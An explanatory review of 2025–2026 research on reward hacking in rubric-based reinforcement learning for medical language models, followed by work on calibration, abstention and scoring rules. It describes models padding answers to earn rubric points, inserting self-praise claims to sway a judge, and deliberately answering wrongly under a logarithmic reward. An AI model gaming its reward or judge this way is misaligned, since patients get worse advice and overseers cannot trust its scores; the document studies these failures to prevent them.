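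Reward hacking, or raising the reward without improving what it should measure, doesn't require any intention on the model's part. Training makes high-scoring text more likely whatever the reason for the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\mathrm{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

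Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the credit from the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when $B$ rises on average while $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays level or falls. Nobody can observe $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ directly, so every study needs a proxy for it.

Suppose the rubric for Mrs Novak's question about ibuprofen gives points for warning her that taking it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. The model writes only "always check new medicines with your doctor", and the judge awards the points anyway. A better judge would fix this error.

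Now suppose the model does give the warning, but only in the ninth paragraph, after advice about posture, fluids and vitamin D. Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly would award full marks, because no criterion covers where the warning should come or how much else the answer may contain, although both matter.

### Credit for what is not there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection with rubrics written by language models. One run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. A panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against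 the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

According to the panel's majority verdict, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria when grading the untrained model's answers, and GPT-OSS-120B about 5%. Training then reinforced whatever earned credit, including the errors. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, weighted by points, all three panel models rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. These figures are probably underestimates because a rejection had to be unanimous.

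HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed the same pattern. In training with the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. In training with the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The weak judge's own scores were still rising near the end of training, so anyone watching only those scores would have seen no reason to stop.

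Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake, including cases from parallel runs on science questions. The examples here are invented:

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Warns about bleeding and names a safer painkiller | Warns about bleeding only |
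| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Tells her to speak to her doctor before taking ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen can interact with warfarin" |
| Accepts a related point | 29.4% | Warns about bleeding | "Ibuprofen can upset your stomach" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

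A model can also learn to persuade the judge with claims about its own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric during rubric training, even when the requested explanation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by giving a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. Training Qwen3-4B on HealthBench raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus.

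Self-praise took hold only at about step 460, whereas a bonus for phrases of blessing had an effect by step 68. Wang and colleagues link the delay to how often the rewarded habit already appears in good answers, because ordinary training reinforces the habit along with those answers. A run that shows no problem after 400 steps may therefore still develop one.

Choosing a judge by its overall agreement with physicians can be misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The physicians had marked most of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them most of the time. Lenient judges did almost perfectly on those criteria and very badly on the rest. The unmet criteria matter more for training, because the model can learn to exploit wrongly awarded points.

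### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the current model the rubric and have it write answers. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\; \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

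If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4, so each token is typically about two thirds as likely without the rubric. A gap close to zero means the model has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with the rubric in its prompt.

Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250, so a developer could have stopped training there, before the model got worse.

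But the gap can't be used to detect a fault in the rubric, because its target is the answers written with the rubric. In the run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving through the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Comparing answers without the rubric

For that comparison, the panel judged answers to 500 medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

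| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics leave out. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the points, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

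Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more claims, including more false ones. Meeting more "contains" criteria was associated with a larger number of false claims, but not a larger share of claims that were false. The larger number still matters because patients are exposed to more false information.

The judges' instructions partly explain this preference. Judges had to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it works against a model that writes three times as much.

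The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the points depend on avoiding something. The panel's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and its safety rating hardly changed. The same model's HealthBench score rose by almost half, even though the panel judged its answers slightly worse.

### Making up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to the way the reward adds up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. One criterion, for instance, is whether the answer states an emergency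 referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only that her baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of those criteria was to avoid wordy answers that distract the user from seeking care.

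The problem with the reward was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than it changed when they rephrased an answer.

Suppose Mrs Novak writes that she hit her head this morning, has a headache and wants to know what to take for it. Because she is on warfarin, she could be bleeding inside her skull and should go to an emergency department now. An invented rubric gives 10 points for that referral and 5 points for each of six other things:

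- explaining why a head injury is dangerous on warfarin
- listing danger signs such as vomiting or confusion
- telling her not to take ibuprofen
- suggesting paracetamol
- suggesting a cold pack
- advising her on how to prevent falls

An answer that meets these six criteria but omits the referral gets 30 of the 40 points. One that says only "go to an emergency department now" gets 10. Because the score is a sum, points for easy advice can make up for the missing referral.

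ProRubric, the method that the paper proposes, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$W_k$ is the total number of points in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, so failing one criterion makes the product zero. Each group also has a failure clause, which voids the group if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

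For Mrs Novak, an urgent-care group could hold the referral, the explanation and the danger signs, for 20 points. Pain relief and aftercare would then have 10 points each. Suppose their failure clauses void them if the advice would keep her at home:

| Answer | Points added up | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six smaller criteria, no referral | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| The referral alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
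| The whole urgent-care group, nothing else | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everything | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When points are added up, the answer without the referral scores 10 points higher than the one that covers urgent care. With grouping, the two answers tie, and with failure clauses as well, the safer answer scores higher. Adding the referral to the first answer raises its score by 10 points under the sum, 20 with grouping, and 40 with both grouping and failure clauses.

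The referral alone now receives no reward, although it is the most important thing to tell her. This is a drawback of all-or-nothing scoring, which can also slow learning. When the researchers put all of a rubric's criteria in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets.

ProRubric still adds together the points from different groups. In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts 32 criteria worth 233 points into four groups, one of which gives 59 points for recognising an emergency. An answer that fails that group can still earn the other 174 points, or 75% of the total, unless another failure clause applies.

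### What grouping recovered

ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for ordinary rubric training, and coverage to 35.0. The untrained model's 54.1 was still far higher. With Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after ordinary rubric training and 45.8 with ProRubric. The researchers tried several other changes on the smaller model:

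| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Points added up, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
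| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a drift penalty ($\beta$ = 0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

The row with unchanged wording is the best evidence against adding up points, because it recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness using the same criteria.

The researchers also conclude that length isn't the cause, because shortening the answers by 42% hardly made them more appropriate. That test is weaker than it looks, since the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The drift penalty cut answers to 4,900 characters and raised appropriateness to 48.0, while coverage stayed above the untrained model's. The penalty changes much more than length, so this result doesn't prove that length made the answers less appropriate. But for a medical model, ProRubric with the penalty looks like a better compromise than ProRubric alone.

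Supervised fine-tuning did even better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3. The researchers trained the same model to copy RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's, but it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Still, the advice in this experiment was better when rubrics were used to select examples to copy than when they were used as the reward.

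### Missing criteria or adding up

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics fail to penalise bad content. The ProRubric researchers think that adding up points lets a model make up for serious failures by doing well on other criteria. Developers need to write new criteria if the first explanation is right, but could keep their existing rubrics and change how they combine the points if the second is.

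Regrouping the same criteria helps, so the arithmetic matters. But about two thirds of the loss remains after regrouping, and ProRubric's failure clauses add new content. The version with one overall score doesn't isolate the effect of the arithmetic either, because a judge that reads the whole checklist and gives a mark from 1 to 10 may deduct points for padding even if no criterion mentions it.

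The ProRubric paper contains a useful test of both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking whether the answer addresses the question, stays on topic and suits the person asking. These are the appropriateness scores for the 4B model:

| | Points added up | ProRubric groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 |

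The new criterion improved the result by 8.2 points with the sum and 6.3 points with groups, so each remedy works largely independently of the other. Even with both, the model ends 11 points below where it started. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of ProRubric because it rewards nearly the same thing that the test measures.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the remedies more directly in *Eat Your Precision*, an October study that used the same model and medical data as Mahmoud and colleagues. They added two criteria to the usual sum, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. A judge without the rubric preferred the resulting model to the untrained one only 4.3% of the time. Giving more weight to criteria about what to avoid raised this to only 8.5%. Changing the weights also failed in the ProRubric study and in *Rubric Dropout* (2026).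 *Rubric Dropout* had more success hiding a random 30% to 50% of the criteria during training.

Ryu and colleagues' method, FORK, checks the answer sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the share of the rubric's points that the answer earns. The reward is their F1 score. An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, so covering more of the rubric can't make up for many unnecessary or incorrect sentences. The judge preferred the model trained with this reward 68.0% of the time, and 74.1% of the time on HealthBench. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under the usual reward.

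This is weaker evidence against adding up scores than it first appears, because FORK also introduces a measure that the rubrics lacked. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the F1 score with a plain average of precision and recall, precision was slightly higher (55.3% against 53.2%), but recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. So a sum can suppress padding if half of it depends on precision. Two extra criteria in a long checklist probably failed because the model could earn far more points from the others.

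Stricter rules aren't always better, either. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) deal with points that make sense only if the answer meets another criterion, such as credit for explaining the dose of a drug that the patient shouldn't take. Cancelling all such points when the other criterion wasn't met gave a score of 54.6 on 500 HealthBench conversations, below the 56.7 for a plain sum. Reducing them according to how strongly the criteria depend on each other gave 62.9. A judge's mistake about the first criterion does more damage when it cancels all the points that depend on it. ProRubric also worked about as well with partial credit for each group, scoring 36.3.

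*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. If the referral were the only essential criterion for Mrs Novak, the answer without it would get zero and the answer with only the referral would keep its 10 points. This is closer to what a doctor would want, but someone has to decide correctly which criteria are essential.

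A decisive experiment would train the same model with and without criteria for harmful or needless content, and with and without grouping the criteria. The grouped version would need to keep the criteria's original weights and wording. Physicians would then compare whole answers without knowing which model wrote them. If grouping alone brought the model back above its untrained level, the main fault would be adding up the scores for separate criteria. That seems unlikely on present evidence, and developers will probably need to change both the criteria and the way their scores are combined.

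### Small models, with language models as judges

All of these experiments used small open models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found the same rise in false credit. They tested the preference for the untrained model's answers only at 7 billion parameters, and trained each version once. The ProRubric team ran each method three times, but tested only single replies from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may know enough medicine to meet the difficult criteria honestly, but these studies didn't test them.

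The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ProRubric study's main judge, and by 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote ProRubric's groups, preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, whereas GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 80% of them.

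Comparisons of language-model judges with clinicians are only partly reassuring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians on HealthBench's criteria, close to the average physician's 0.65. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), however, all four language-model judges accepted answers as appropriate more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points on 50 test items. Adding judges didn't make the verdicts more valid.

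None of the three studies of preferences had clinicians compare a model's answers from before and after training. Such a comparison would need several clinicians for each answer to be reliable. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians who graded the same answers agreed on only 75.6% of the criteria.

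## Overconfidence, calibration and declining to answer

The rewards described so far mostly score what a text says, not how confident the reader should be in each finding. Suppose a model reports a consolidation and a small effusion on Mrs Novak's X-ray. If the consolidation is nearly certain but the effusion is little better than a guess, her doctor needs to know. The model could state its confidence as a number, hedge its wording, or decline to comment on the effusion.

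### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and tone

Accuracy is how often a model is right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone is no guide to any of these. "Ibuprofen is fine for you" sounds equally sure whether the model had a 95% or a 50% chance of being right.

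The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence, often ten groups, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of right answers in a group and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the group's average confidence. For discrimination they use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

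Two invented models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the right answers, 95% for the wrong ones | 70% | 0.28 | 1 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. The second is badly overconfident, yet a doctor who checked every answer with confidence below 97% would find all 30 errors.

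In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on questions about medical images. All eight models they tested, which are openly available and have 2 to 38 billion parameters, were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were not better calibrated, and none of the prompt wordings tested helped consistently.

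Platt scaling, a simple correction applied afterwards, did far better. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into a more realistic one. On open-ended questions, it cut the mid-sized models' average ECE from 0.419 to 0.042. But the curve always rises, so it can't change how the answers rank by confidence. Wrong answers that ranked above right ones stayed there, and the AUROC didn't change.

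To change how answers rank by confidence, Byun and colleagues added a second signal that compares the model's output before and after a change to the image. An answer that barely depends on the image is more likely to be a hallucination. With this signal, the AUROC of stated confidence on open-ended questions rose by 10 percentage points on average. Since a correction that takes little compute already removes most of the calibration error, a training method has to improve discrimination to add much.

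### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

The exam rewards described earlier give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, it gets 0.3 on average for guessing and 0 for saying "I don't know", so guessing has a higher average reward whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Deducting points for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $w$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - w(1-p)$ on average. This is above zero only when

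$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With a penalty of 4, answering raises the expected reward only when the model's chance of being correct is above 80%. A threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, so a threshold of 95% requires a penalty of 19. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, credit this rule to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues.

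Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a version of this on MedMCQA, the collection of medical exam questions. They added "I don't know" to the four options and trained two small models with GRPO. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and the reward for abstaining varied between runs. With an abstention reward of $r$, answering pays when $p$ is above $(1+r)/2$, which gives the second column here. The other columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

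| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite, 2B (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen3, 4B (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The results roughly match what the expected rewards would predict. At −0.5, even a blind guess among four options earns as much on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, the smaller model stopped answering altogether. It had been right less than half the time, so answering everything would have earned it slightly less than zero on average. It would have earned more than by always abstaining if it had answered only the questions it was likely to get right. But once every sampled answer is "I don't know", GRPO has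 no differences in reward to learn from.

The larger model kept answering questions after training. Before training, with the option to abstain, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3, it gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 fewer right ones. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences between runs mean little.

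### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A penalty for wrong answers sets one confidence threshold for answering, which applies to every reader. If the model states a probability instead, each reader can choose a threshold, but the reward must then favor honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule does this because its average score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance of being right. One example is the logarithmic score, which gives $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

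Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its expected score is

$$0.6 \log 0.6 + 0.4 \log 0.4 = -0.67$$

If the model states 95%, its expected score is −1.23, because overstating its confidence raises the score slightly when the answer is right but lowers it a lot when the answer is wrong.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, so that stating 60% loses 0.4 points if the answer is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time then loses 0.48 points on average by stating 60%, but only 0.40 by claiming to be 100% sure. Squaring the distance fixes this. Under the resulting rule, called the Brier score, the same model loses 0.24 points on average by stating 60% and 0.36 by stating 95%.

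A proper score on its own rewards honesty but not effort. A model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding the Brier score to the usual reward for being right:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their proof that this rewards both accuracy and calibration has two steps. For any given answer, the first term does not depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence is the true chance $p$, because the Brier score is proper. Substituting $q = p$ then gives an expected reward of

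$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The proof doesn't work for the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no limit. The table shows the expected reward for an honest model when either score is added to the reward for being right:

| Chance of being right | With the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
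| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic version, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt earns more only when that chance is above about 65%. They also found this form of reward hacking in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on general-knowledge questions with some of the source texts removed. Accuracy on the easy questions was 63% with a right-or-wrong reward and 20% with the logarithmic version. On the hard questions it was 21% and 2%. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with the logarithmic version. With the Brier version, it stayed close to the right-or-wrong results on both sets. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which could look like admirable caution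 in a medical model.

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Asking the second model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only lowered its ECE to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

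The improvement was smaller on six question sets that the model had not trained on. Right-or-wrong training raised ECE on these sets from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. None of the test sets was clinical.

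Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models trained to write their confidence as text use only a few values, and often give the same value to right and wrong answers. In their tests on mathematics and programming, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* left only 12 to 15 usable thresholds. A radiology department might, for example, have time to check only the least certain fifth of its reports, but if the least certain half are all marked 90%, no threshold can select that fifth.

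Their alternative reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates confidence from their relative probability. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of through a reward. The method gave hundreds of usable thresholds. Among the half of the mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.2% for the earlier method, which is a worthwhile improvement but still leaves the earlier method some use.

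### Confidence in radiology reports

Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied a scoring rule to chest X-ray reports in March 2026. Their method, ConRad, trains MedGemma-4B to finish each report with a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10 to get the confidence $q$. A report is rarely just right or wrong, so they use its GREEN score $s$ (a judge's comparison with the radiologist's report) in place of a yes-or-no outcome:

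$$R = \lambda\,[\,s \log q + (1-s)\log(1-q)\,]$$

The factor $\lambda$ is 100. The flawed report on Mrs Novak's X-ray in the earlier example had a GREEN score of 0.25. Without $\lambda$, the reward for that report would be −0.57 at a confidence of 3 out of 10 and −1.75 at a confidence of 9.

ConRad uses the logarithmic score, which led models in the other study to give wrong answers on purpose. ConRad avoids that problem by updating only the tokens that state the confidence, so the reward can't train the model to write a bad report and correctly predict that it is bad.

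ConRad used 3,000 training examples from MIMIC-CXR. These are the results on test examinations from the same collection:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Correlation with GREEN | Average GREEN of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for a number | 0.642 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
| SFT on GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Agreement among several sampled reports | 0.436 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
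| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.121 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

The main result, a fall in ECE from 0.642 to 0.106, is less impressive than it looks. The average GREEN score was 0.252, so a model that wrote "3 out of 10" under every report would have a lower ECE, about 0.05. The correlation of 0.431 is better evidence, because a model that gave every report the same score could not produce it.

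The probe, the small network in the fourth row, came close to ConRad on both measures, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The reports it scored were also better. Asking MedGemma for a confidence score lowered the quality of its reports, probably because the request differs from its original training data, and ConRad's training did not recover the loss. A hospital that can access the model's internal state might reasonably prefer the probe, although ConRad has the advantage of putting the confidence score in the text itself.

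Calibration carried over well to IU X-ray, the other public collection, which ConRad had not trained on. There, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034.

Confidence in single sentences would be more useful, because a radiologist could go straight to the doubtful ones. ConRad's second version gives a number after each sentence and trains it on whether the reference report supports that sentence. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239, and AUROC rose only from 0.558 to 0.633. If one picks a supported and an unsupported sentence at random, the supported one has the higher confidence less than two times in three. The table shows what happens when one keeps only the more confident sentences:

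| Confidence | Sentences kept | Supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| 6 or more | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| 8 or more | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

The trained model gave full confidence to 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the reference report did not support about a third of those. Some of the unsupported sentences may be true, since radiologists don't write down everything the film shows. The untrained model gave full confidence to 1,379 sentences, of which 44.7% had support, barely above the rate for all its sentences.

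Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review rather than deleting them, because deletion also removes correct findings. As a rough estimate from the table, flagging every sentence scored below 6 would mark about 27% of all sentences and catch about 33% of the unsupported ones. Raising the threshold to 8 would mark two thirds of all sentences and catch three quarters of the unsupported ones. Neither threshold is much better than choosing sentences at random, and these estimates don't account for whether clinicians act on the flags.

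In a small clinical test, three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports from 1 to 5. The correlation between ConRad's report-level confidence and the average rating was 0.268, compared with 0.069 for the untrained model. AUROC was 0.644 and ECE was 0.099. A stricter test counted a report as acceptable only if most raters accepted every sentence. The correlation was then 0.103, AUROC was 0.610 and ECE was 0.220. The paper is too generous in describing the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, because with 50 reports, a correlation of 0.268 is barely distinguishable from zero.

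A deeper problem is that the model learned to predict an automatic score. If it correctly reports an effusion that the radiologist overlooked, the GREEN score falls and the reward favours lower confidence. A doctor may also misread a confidence of "8 out of 10" as an 80% chance that the report is right. It means that the model expects a GREEN score of 0.8, which a report can reach with four matched findings and one clinically significant error.

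### Betting on a diagnosis

A diagnosis is easier to score because the record usually states what the patient turned out to have. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a system called LA-CDM on records from a collection of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

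The system starts with the patient's history. One part names the most likely disease and states a confidence from 0 to 10. A second part reads this and either orders a test, whose result it then receives, or gives a final diagnosis. Both parts are the same 7-billion-parameter model with different instructions. Training alternates between three goals:

- SFT on the correct disease improves the first part's guesses.
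- A reward based on the logarithmic score improves its confidence. The paper describes this as a bet: a confident right answer wins the most and a confident wrong one loses the most.
- A reward for the right final diagnosis, minus the cost of the tests, improves the choice of tests.

Training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.069 to 0.037 and raised the accuracy of the first part's guesses from 75.7% to 81.9%. The alternating supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably keeps the model from settling on wrong answers. The accuracy of final diagnoses, averaged over the four diseases, rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, while the average cost of tests fell from about $1,520 to $1,300 per patient. A model that received every available result at once reached 92.8% accuracy, with tests costing about $3,790 per patient.

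It is unclear how much the calibrated confidence contributed. When the researchers removed the first part of the system, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 78.5% (in runs without the cost of tests), but this removed both the suggested disease and the confidence. A cleaner test would keep the suggested disease and hide only the confidence.

The setting also makes calibration easier than it would be in an emergency department, because every patient has one of four diseases and the model never has to recognise that a patient has something else. Results are available only for tests that the patient's doctors ordered, so the model learns to skip unnecessary tests but not to find better ones than the doctors chose.

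### Recognising that a fact is missing

A patient might ask a model whether she can take ibuprofen without mentioning that she takes warfarin, and taking the two together raises her risk of bleeding. Asking what other medicines she takes would help her more than a well-calibrated estimate that ibuprofen is 70% likely to be safe.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether models notice missing information. It presents each medical exam question in four versions: as written, with an added option to abstain, with a key fact removed, and with both changes. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns the model's probabilities into a set of plausible options that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty.

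Giving models the option to abstain increased their uncertainty far more than removing the key fact did. The reverse would be safer, since the missing fact is the reason to hesitate. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Qwen models abstained slightly less with their reasoning mode switched on.

The team also had people judge a sample of the questions with missing facts. They considered abstaining appropriate in 77.55% of cases. When a model abstained, it was right to do so 71.43% of the time, but it abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where it should have. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstaining, with five appropriate abstentions out of seven. The exact rate is uncertain with so few questions, but missing 33 of 38 cases is a poor result.

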